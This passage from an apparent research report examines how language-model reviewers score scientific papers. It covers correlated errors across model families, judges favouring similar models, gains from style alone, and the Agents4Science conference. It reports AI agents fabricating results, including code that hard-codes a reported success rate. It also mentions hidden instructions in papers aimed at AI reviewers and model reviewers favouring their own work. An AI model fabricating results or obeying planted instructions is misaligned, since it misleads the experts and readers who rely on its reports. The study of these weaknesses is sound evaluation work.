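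The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 five-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4. They would pick the same one of the four wrong options on about 1 of those 4 questions. The expected agreement is therefore 65%.

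Now suppose both models are right on 74 questions and both wrong on 14, and they choose the same wrong option on 12 of those 14. They agree on 86 questions, so CAPA is (0.86 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.60. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely.

If the two models had chosen different wrong options on all 14 questions, they would have agreed on only 74 questions, and CAPA would be 0.26. Error correlation would be about 0.63 in both cases, because it depends only on whether each answer is wrong. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that lean slightly towards different options count as more alike than two that are each certain of a different one.

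The example also shows how similarity can raise a score even when style plays no part. If one of these models grades the other without an answer key, marking an answer correct whenever it would have given the same one, it passes 86 of the other model's answers. It passes only 65 from an independent model that also got 80 right. The grader accepts 12 of the similar model's 20 wrong answers and 1 of the independent model's, and it rejects 6 right answers from the similar model and 16 from the independent one.

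### Scores that rise with similarity

Goel and colleagues tested whether real judges behave like this. They took 8,707 hard questions from 14 subjects and had 39 models answer each one twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

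Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this reflects ability, because good models resemble good judges and also deserve higher scores. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and all remained statistically significant. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

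The most natural explanation is that the judges shared false beliefs with the models they judged. They had to decide whether an answer was correct, not whether it was well written, and without an answer key they had to rely largely on what they would have answered. But the experiment doesn't prove this, because style could have affected some verdicts, and some models may have done better in free text than their multiple-choice accuracy suggests. Goel and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to a judge without making it worse. Research papers also differ from exam answers because they present evidence that a reviewer can check.

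To test whether models are becoming more alike, the team sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models had higher CAPA, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of the increase. If that trend has continued, choosing a reviewer from a different developer now gives an operator less protection than it used to.

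The nine judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral series, which are now old. Awuni and colleagues published more recently but tested models of the same generation. The medical and child-safety studies test whether judges favour a model or its family, so they don't show whether the models' mistakes have kept converging.

### Model reviewers and model-written research

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference with 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and model-written papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 produced the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text. In the study's current version, three models, each from a different developer, ran the whole review process. Each paper received three reports, a reply from simulated authors and a final score out of 10, and needed a 6 to be accepted.

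| Reviewer | Human papers: average score | Model papers: average score | Human papers accepted | Model papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewers scored the model-written papers higher. Two of them also accepted model-written papers at a rate over 20 percentage points higher. The differences in average score look small, but they had a large effect on acceptances because so many papers were close to the pass mark. If the DeepSeek reviewer had a special preference for its own family, it should have shown the widest gap, but its gap in scores was smaller than GPT-5.5's and its gap in acceptances was slightly smaller than Gemini's.

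The model-written papers did not deserve acceptance as research, whatever the quality of the manuscripts, because the writing system had predicted their results. Running the experiments would have cost too much. The team capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. A human reviewer with only the manuscript might also have missed that the results were predicted, but a filter that works from manuscripts alone would have sent most of these papers on to experts.

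To compare the scores with human judgment, the team took the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper outscored the human-written one by the most. Two annotators with graduate training judged each pair without knowing which paper a model had written. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

These percentages don't show how often people would prefer the human paper across all the pairs. If the large leads came mostly from scoring mistakes, the 15 pairs contain the reviewers' worst errors, and people would disagree with the scores less in the other pairs. If the scores tracked quality at all, these are the pairs in which the model's paper was most likely to be better, and people might prefer the human paper even more often in the rest. A random sample of pairs would have avoided this problem. The sample is also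 small. The percentages correspond to 17 judgments against 10, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if people had no preference.

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* by having people rate every research plan. For each of eight projects, a human expert, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers and two newer models then rated all 32 plans without being told who wrote them.

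The human reviewers gave the model-written plans an average of 3.51 out of 5 and the human-written plans 3.52. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the model-written plans 4.47 and the human-written plans 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47, respectively. Unless the human reviewers overlooked something, the model-written plans didn't deserve the extra nearly a point they got from the model reviewers. However, the human reviewers often disagreed with each other, and not all were specialists in each topic.

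A preference for familiar style fits these results best. The models' marks for clarity favoured the model-written plans by more than a point, although the human reviewers saw almost no difference. For the choice of methods, the gap was about 0.6 to 0.75 points. Both models also correctly identified every plan as human-written or model-written. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that recognised only two-thirds of the model-written plans, favoured them by about half a point. Shared misjudgments may also have contributed, because the human reviewers marked the model-written plans lowest for feasibility and timing, and the model reviewers were more generous on those criteria too.

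Evidence from real reviews is weaker. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined over 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to detect help from a model. At ICLR, reviewers who used models scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points that looks like favouritism.

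When Sharma and colleagues compared model-assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, most of the extra generosity towards model-assisted papers disappeared, leaving about 0.1 points, which could be chance. Reviewers who used models were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the model-assisted papers were weak. The team also had GPT-4o review papers alone. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7, so its scores automatically look most generous for the weakest papers.

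A person still chose the score in the real reviews, and many of the model-assisted papers were probably human research with some machine-written text. The study therefore gives little evidence of how a fully automatic filter would treat research done entirely by models. It does show that model-written papers can score higher on average even when reviewers don't favour them.

### Reviewers and authors from the same developer

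*LLM-REVal* used writers from only one model family, so it can't separate family preference from each reviewer's general preference for model-written papers. Liu and colleagues had two reviewers whose developers had also supplied writers, and found no preference for the same developer. Claude's plans scored 4.25 from Claude and 4.16 from ChatGPT, while ChatGPT's plans scored 4.63 from Claude and 4.66 from ChatGPT. Each reviewer scored plans from its own developer's model slightly higher than the other reviewer did, but the differences were far smaller than the variation between projects.

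*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on full research papers. Three agents, Claude Code (using Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5), each carried out and wrote up 39 computer science projects. Each agent then reviewed all 117 papers, with access to the code and logs behind them. The table gives the average marks out of 10.

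| Papers written by | Marks from Claude Code | Marks from Codex | Marks from Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Codex | 4.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Kimi Code | 3.2 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| All three agents | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in strictness matter much more than self-favouring. Kimi Code was the most lenient reviewer but gave its own papers its lowest marks. As in the study of model families, though, the quality of an author's papers can hide a bias. Kimi Code's papers were the weakest, so a test for self-favouring needs to compare how far below its usual mark each reviewer scored them.

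By that comparison, all three agents favoured their own papers. Codex marked its own papers about 1 point above its average, while the other two agents gave Codex's papers almost exactly their own average marks. The advantage was about 0.4 points for Claude Code and 0.2 for Kimi Code, small enough that either could be chance.

Codex's advantage may reflect the quality of its papers. When the research team checked the papers by hand, the reported results conflicted with the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. A reviewer that gave the most weight to such conflicts would rate Codex's papers highest regardless of who wrote them. The experiment also compares reviews by the same agent with reviews by other developers' agents, so it tests self-preference, not how a model rates work by a related model.

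None of this rules out the possibility that model reviewers favour research papers written by models from their own family. To separate the explanations, an experiment would need writers and reviewers from several model families, papers with known errors, and a second version of each paper in a different style.

### Sensitivity to wording

Rewriting a paper while keeping its claims and evidence the same tests the effect of style more directly. Li and colleagues had a model polish the human papers in their simulation, paragraph by paragraph. Papers that averaged 5.69 rose to 5.94 when the model had polished 40% of the text. The pass mark was 6, so a gain of this size is enough to move a borderline paper from rejection to acceptance.

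Better writing can justify a higher mark for the writing, but not for the science. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested whether six model reviewers make this distinction. Rewriting papers to change only how proficient the English seemed changed the reviewers' marks for clarity but not their overall ratings. When the rewriting changed how confident a paper sounded, all six gave the more confident version higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, although the science was identical.

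*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a study of over 99,000 articles from Britain's national research assessment. In many fields, complex language in the abstract was more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with estimates of expert scores. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewording alone can raise model reviewers' scores.

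### Papers about failures and risks

Model reviewers can also agree in giving good work low scores. In *LLM-REVal*, the writing system revised rejected papers, including human-written ones, in response to the reviews and resubmitted them for up to six rounds. Most of the human-written papers that kept scoring poorly were about limitations or risks, such as audits for bias and studies of how models fail. The real ICLR had accepted several of them.

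To check that these papers weren't simply worse, Li and colleagues paired each one with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same score from ICLR's human reviewers. On average, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro both scored the papers about limitations 0.475 points lower than the papers they were paired with, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower. The team suspects that training models to give positive responses makes them mark down papers with a negative message, but did not test this. A second review from another of these developers' models would probably have marked such a paper down too.

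## Whether different models miss the same flaws

An operator who distrusts a single model reviewer can add a second from another developer's model family. The second reviewer helps only if it catches flaws that the first misses, and a different developer doesn't guarantee that.

### Eight models on the same papers

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. Each model came from a different family (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi), according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The team compared the models with recorded human judgments at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the discussion among reviewers, and the decision of the area chair, a senior reviewer who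 weighs the reports.

A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, and Kimi K3 came closest to the human scores. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

These results fit the formula for the effective number of reviewers. If models and humans are equally accurate, but errors have a correlation of 0.12 between humans and 0.37 between models, eight models are equivalent to about 2.7 humans. Four models are already equivalent to 2.2 humans, and adding more models can never raise the total above about 3.5.

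A panel worth nearly three human reviewers is still useful, since ICLR collected about four reviews per paper for its 2026 meeting. The 23,652 model reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cost an average of 5.8 cents each at October 2026 prices, so eight would cost less than 50 cents.

The panel did worse on the written criticisms. Together, the eight models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. One model in the study of *Nature*-family papers raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms. If eight models each did that independently, together they would miss only 0.73⁸, or about 8%. The two studies used different papers and matching rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models' omissions overlap heavily.

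Human criticisms are an imperfect standard, however. In the *Nature*-family study, experts judged about 8% of the best-rated human reviewers' criticisms and 21% of the lowest-rated reviewers' to be incorrect or unclear. A panel that rightly left out such criticisms would still lose marks for missing them. Newsroom America also points out that the main measure of omissions gives models no credit for concerns that only they raised.

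The same problem affects the scoring errors. If six models notice a real flaw that the human reviewers overlooked, all six will score the paper lower than the humans did, and the analysis will count six matching errors. In the *Nature*-family study, experts judged about 82% of the criticisms raised only by models to be correct, so this could happen often. The higher correlation therefore shows that models depart from human opinion in the same direction, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong when they disagree with humans.

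The submissions were also public, many of them for years, so some models may have memorized the papers or their review outcomes. That would make single models match human judgment more closely than they would on new work.

### Discussion and the six remedies

Human reviewers can correct each other when they discuss a paper, but the model reviewers kept their shared errors when Wei and colleagues took them through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. Newsroom America reports that reading each other's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

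Suppose three models give a paper 6, 7 and 8, and it deserves a 4. If discussion brings all three to 7, the average is as wrong as before, but an operator who treats agreement as a sign of confidence will now trust it more. It is safer to record each model's score before it reads the others' reviews.

The team also had nine models act as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they used AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they used the human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper the conference had rejected after reading AI reviews, but most of them rejected it after reading the human ones. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the real area chairs had based their decisions partly on those reviews.

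Wei's team tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, prompts that highlighted missed weaknesses, and measures to discourage conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

To be useful, a remedy has to make the models' errors less correlated and also improve their scores. Adding a random number to every score would make the errors less correlated, but the scores would get worse. Replacing weak models with strong ones could improve the scores but make the errors more similar. Wei and colleagues conclude that model reviews are useful for raising concerns, but caution against letting model panels score papers without a human involved.

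Pointing out a weakness may not help if the model's score doesn't reflect it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a test on 60 papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. The experimenters changed five numbers in each paper's text to contradict the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews from each model reviewer quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, while about one in ten reviews of the unaltered papers quoted such a number by coincidence. Yet the five errors lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

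In some of those reviews, the model may have repeated a wrong number in its summary without detecting the contradiction. Either way, every reviewer in the test had the same weakness, and a filter based on their scores would have treated the damaged papers almost like the clean ones.

### Wrong answers that models share

Exam questions have an answer key, so researchers can study shared errors on them without relying on human opinion. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used many models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

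On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

The team then estimated how much shared features contributed. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture (the basic design of the network) raised it by another 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. Filter operators will want accurate reviewers, but accurate models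 make the most similar errors, even when they come from different developers.

Models from different developers can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Other exams show similar patterns. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same wrong answer. A few of these questions may have a wrong answer key, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same kind of agreement. In that study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

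In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting doesn't identify which one. Shared errors are only part of the reason the vote did worse than the best model, because weaker models can outvote a strong one even if their errors are independent.

These percentages can't be used as miss rates for a filter. The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A reviewer that fails to report a flaw also isn't choosing among wrong options. A tempting wrong option would attract many people too, and the leaderboards include no human answers for comparison.

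Kim, Garg and colleagues also studied a task closer to review, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The models' errors, measured as differences from human ratings, correlated at about 0.65, and whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference. The correlation is probably too high, because any oddity in a human rating affects every model's measured error.

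They then simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent rankings would have excluded about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the excluded applicants may have deserved their low rankings. Still, a rejected author has less reason to expect a different result from the next journal's model than the variety of developers suggests.

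### Whether difficulty explains the shared errors

Two models can fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, published on the research site Future Shock, Zinner (2026) argues that difficulty accounts for most of the overlap. The main analysis covered 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between two models was 0.498, well above the 0 expected of independent models. After Zinner adjusted for difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018.

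The adjustment uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, researchers treat the models as the people taking the exam. In the two-parameter version that Zinner used, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with log-odds

a(θ − d)

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The analyst estimates these values from all the answers, then subtracts each predicted probability from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two models fail together only because the questions are hard, the remainders should be uncorrelated.

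But the models' own answers determine which questions count as difficult. If every model repeats the same falsehood, questions about it will look extremely hard, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the shared error along with the effect of ordinary difficulty.

A result near zero is almost unavoidable, because a standard fit sets each question's difficulty so that the models' remainders on that question add up to about zero. In the simplest case, where every model answers every question and all the remainders vary equally, 395 models must have an average correlation of −1/394, whatever caused their failures. The arithmetic doesn't fix Zinner's figure exactly, because that figure is a median over the 3,253 pairs, out of 77,815 possible, that had enough questions in common. Still, a result near zero shows only that the typical pair has little in common beyond what the models share as a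 group, so it can't rule out errors that all the models share.

Testing for shared blind spots requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from models. Kohli used disagreement among human annotators. In the study, nine language models from seven families each labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and difficulty as measured by human disagreement could account for only about 0.06 of that.

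All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, which would be expected to happen less than once if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time, and that question difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when the questions were grouped more finely.

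Kohli and Zinner can therefore both be right. Models mostly fail together on questions that are hard for models, and many of those questions aren't especially hard for people. Kohli's test has its own weakness, though, because it counts an answer as an error if it differs from the majority of annotators, and people often disagree on these questions.

Differences in difficulty between papers also don't seem to fully explain the models' correlated errors in the peer-review results. Human reviewers read the same papers, so if some papers are hard for everyone to judge, human errors should be correlated too. They were, but only a quarter to a half as strongly as the models' errors. Subtracting the human correlation as a rough allowance for difficulty leaves half to three-quarters of the models' correlation unexplained.

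Human scores may contain more random noise, which would lower the correlation between human errors, but this explains at most part of why models' errors are more correlated. If models had less noise and no biases of their own, they would agree with human reviewers better than the humans agree with each other. Wei and colleagues found that they agree only about equally well. Part of the difference must therefore come from something that models share with each other but not with people, which could be a bias or real flaws that the people overlooked.

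Zinner also ran a newer test in which ten models answered 1,500 new questions. After adjusting for difficulty, Zinner still found a small positive dependence between failures across families, estimated at 0.068 with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093. When the models received severely conflicting instructions, they failed together more than four times as often. A paper with hidden text addressed to AI reviewers might make them fail together in a similar way, although Zinner didn't test that.

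### Where models differ

Some models disagree so much that they look like independent reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six models rated the same 150 papers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43 out of 10. The correlations between pairs of models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. The lowest is about the same as the correlation between two human reviewers at ICLR 2027.

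Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found even larger differences. Four models reviewed 200 articles published in 2026 in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

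Differences in strictness and skill don't show that models miss different flaws. The best model missed 39.5% of the planted flaws and the worst missed 83.0%. If the worst found only flaws that the best also found, the two together would still miss 39.5%. If it found only flaws that the best missed, they would miss 22.5%. The detection rates fit either case, so an operator needs to know which flaws each model found.

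Most models share some of the habits that set them apart from human reviewers. Li, Xiong and colleagues call the failure to mention poor writing the models' clearest shared blind spot, and Ghosh and colleagues found that every recent model they tested made heavy use of the appendix.

Models can also agree with each other about what makes work good when experts disagree with them. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, compared literature reviews written by AI agents. The models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so their judgments reflected more than personal taste. The study suggests that both models overvalue fluent writing and tidy formatting, and give too little weight to whether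 the cited literature supports the claims.

Baumann and colleagues compared the wording and meaning of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews across different papers. Fully AI-generated reviews were only slightly more uniform than all other reviews, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467. This measure is cruder, because similarity between reviews of different papers reflects stock phrases and concerns more than missed flaws.

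### What a reviewer from another family adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, made the most direct measurement of the benefit of switching model families. They used 15 open models from five families and five collections of true and false claims. They mainly trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, rather than relying on the models' written answers. They then counted how often the probes for two models accepted the same false claim.

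With one kind of probe, pairs of models from the same family had an error correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another kind of probe, the correlation was 0.42 for same-family pairs and 0.35 for different-family pairs, but the share that both accepted was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The choice of particular models mattered far more than family, since the share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

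The earlier example of 1,000 findings, 300 of them flawed, shows why the benefit is so small. The table uses Gorbett and colleagues' first two correlations and assumes either reviewer can reject a finding.

| Pair of reviewers | Miss rates | Error correlation | Flawed findings let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 29 |
| Different families, equally good | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 24 |
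| Different families, second one weaker | 20% and 26% | 0.26 | 29 |
| Same family, both better | 17% and 17% | 0.36 | 24 |

Switching to an equally good reviewer from another family stops about five more flawed findings. If the reviewers' errors were independent, it would stop 17 more. The benefit disappears if the new reviewer misses 26% of flaws instead of 20%. Reducing both reviewers' miss rates to 17% helps as much as changing family.

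When either reviewer can reject a finding, the switch also causes the pair to discard more sound findings. Suppose each reviewer raises a false alarm on 10% of the 700 sound findings, and changing family lowers the correlation of false alarms by the same amount. The pair then discards about 117 sound findings instead of 110, so the operator loses six or seven more sound findings to stop five more flawed ones.

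On this evidence, switching to a model from another family helps a little if the new model is about as good as the one it replaces. The leaderboard results support this, since sharing a developer added only 2 to 7 points to agreement on wrong answers. Zinner found almost no match between developers and the groups of models that failed together. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the match was 0.012 for 127 models in the large analysis and −0.071 in the newer panel. For paper review itself, the best evidence is that eight families together were worth at most three people, and that diversifying the models was among the remedies that failed.

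Mixing families may still be worthwhile, because a second family costs little and limits the damage from faults specific to one developer's model, such as a sudden increase in harshness after an update or a preference for its own papers. In both of Zinner's tests, replacing a model also reduced joint failures more than giving models different sources of evidence did, though Zinner had expected the opposite. The replacements changed other parts of the setup besides the developer, so they don't isolate the effect of family.

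It is uncertain how much pairing different models would improve paper review, because Gorbett and colleagues tested short factual claims, and a reviewer that can follow a paper's argument or run its code might make different errors. An operator could find out for a particular filter by giving several candidate pairs of models the same papers with known flaws and counting the flaws that both models in each pair miss. Pairs vary so much that this count would be a better guide to choosing one than knowing who developed the models.

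### Finding shared errors without an answer key

An operator who has no papers with known flaws can still detect some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues propose giving two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error. The operator doesn't need to know which claim is true.

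Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the check reveals 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and the check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

The check therefore gives a minimum for shared errors, and the true number can be much higher. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset and models. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%. A filter could use a similar check by asking each model to review a paper's main claim both as written and reversed, but finding few contradictions wouldn't show that the models were right.

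Some operators take a simpler approach and send people only the items on which the models disagree. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines this approach for four systems that searched companies' annual reports for debt covenants, the conditions lenders set on loans. Some of the financial limits in these covenants appear only in attachments to the reports. Including the attachments changed all four systems' answers on the same 310 reports.

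An operator who checked only disagreements would have accepted about 89% of the reports without human review, including all 310 of those. The systems agreed on them because they all worked from the same incomplete text, and a fifth system from another developer would have had the same problem. Model reviewers have a similar problem when they all receive a paper without its code or supplementary files.

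## Systems in which model reviewers decided what experts read

In most studies so far, a model reviewer's mistakes did not affect what anyone read, but in a few real projects a model's verdict decided which work reached human experts. A conference in October 2025 came closest to a working filter.

### The Agents4Science conference

In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe a conference they organised for research led by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Every paper had an AI as its main author, and people could be co-authors. The organisers received 315 submissions and dropped 62 incomplete ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the remaining 253 papers from 1 to 6. A human expert then read each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0, without seeing the models'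 reviews, and the organisers accepted 48 after weighing both kinds of review. They rejected 174 papers, 69% of the 253, on the models' scores alone.

The organisers had tuned the models' instructions on papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2025, so that the models' scores matched the human scores as closely as possible. Those were ordinary machine-learning papers, but Agents4Science took AI-led work from every science, and more than a third of it came from outside AI and machine learning. The tuning also left the three models very unequal in strictness, with average marks of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini. A typical paper therefore received 9.53 points in total and needed 12 to pass. It would have passed if all three models had scored like Gemini, and would have fallen short by about 5 points instead of 2.5 if all three had scored like GPT-5.

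The models' averages affected how many papers passed but not how the papers ranked. Subtracting 1.93 from each of Gemini's marks would lower its average to GPT-5's without changing the order of the papers. A model has more influence on the ranking when its marks vary more, so high marks alone don't support the claim in a blog post, *can ai replace human paper reviewers*, that the generous model outweighed the other two. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues report only the averages, so it isn't clear which model had the most influence.

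With the pass mark fixed at 4.0, though, Gemini's higher marks could pass a paper that the other two models rated poorly. Marks of 3 from GPT-5, 3 from Claude and 6 from Gemini average exactly 4.0, so an expert reads the paper. A paper with marks of 3, 4 and 4 averages 3.67 and is rejected, even though the two stricter models gave it higher marks in total than the first paper. Gemini also differed most from the experts. It called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected the paper of showing only its favourable results.

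On the 79 papers that experts read, GPT-5's marks differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. These figures are weak evidence of how closely the models would match experts on the other 174 papers, because experts marked only the papers that the models had already scored highly (the selective labels problem).

The figures are also a weak test on the 79 themselves. A model can have a small average difference from the experts just by being about as strict as they are, even if it can't tell their favourite papers from the rest. A reviewer that gave every paper the experts' most common mark might do well.

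The gap between Gemini's marks and the experts' suggests that the filter overrated what it passed. Gemini's marks can't exceed 6, so if it almost always marked these papers higher than the experts did, the experts' average was at most about 3.3, well below the 4.0 that the models' average had to reach. Some of this overrating would happen with any noisy filter, because a pass mark lets through papers whose scores happened to be too high and rejects papers whose scores happened to be too low. Experts read only the first group, so they couldn't correct the scores of the second.

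The organisers accepted 61% of the papers that experts read, but they used the models' reviews in those decisions, so the 61% isn't an independent measure of the filter's precision. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, the Stanford astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, one of the human reviewers, says the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important." That may be because none of the 253 papers was important, or because the models' scores didn't pick out the ones that were.

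The reviewing models also came from the same families as many of the authors. Among the accepted papers, 62.5% credited a GPT model, a third credited Gemini and a third credited Claude. A preference for work by similar models could therefore have affected which papers passed, but the organisers don't give the shares for rejected papers, so the two groups can't be compared.

### Later checks on the rejected papers

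Anyone can read the 174 papers, because the conference made every submission and review public. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* lists accepted and rejected papers together, with their scores and the results of an AI agent's audit of their code. In its answers to prospective authors, Agents4Science encouraged the community to point out mistakes by the AI agents. This is more likely to reveal flaws than overlooked merits, because readers looking for mistakes have little reason to report that a rejected paper was good.

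The most thorough later check was also automated: in *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent compare papers with their code. They counted any mismatch between a paper's description or results and what its code did as a fabrication, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. They examined all 27 accepted Agents4Science papers that came with code, and 27 rejected ones. The agent found at least one fabrication in 16 of the accepted papers (59.3%) and 22 of the rejected ones (81.5%), a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small.

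In a sample of 30 papers from several sources, people confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that the agent reported, but the sample included only five accepted and five rejected papers from the conference. The rejected group may also include some of the 31 papers that experts had read before the organisers rejected them.

The audit shows that many rejected papers had serious faults. The agent found no fabrication in five of the 27, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues didn't ask whether those five deserved an expert's time. Neither they nor the organisers report that experts went back to the 174 to look for good papers.

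According to the same audit, the conference's model reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims, or 13.8%. In one submission, the code set a success rate of 0.85 in advance and added random variation, and the paper then reported a success rate of 85.5%. Nothing in the text contradicts that number, so a human expert who reads only the paper can't detect the fabrication either. This may be why more than half of the accepted papers with code contained fabrications. Expert review after the model filter is a much weaker safeguard when neither the model reviewers nor the experts check the code.

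The organisers also ran two narrower checks. One searched the web for every reference and flagged possibly invented ones in 56% of the submissions. The other looked for hidden instructions to the model reviewers and found them in two papers, neither of which the conference accepted. The Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc) continued the approach in July 2026, inviting AI systems to act as authors and reviewers.

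### The screening of 700 Erdős problems

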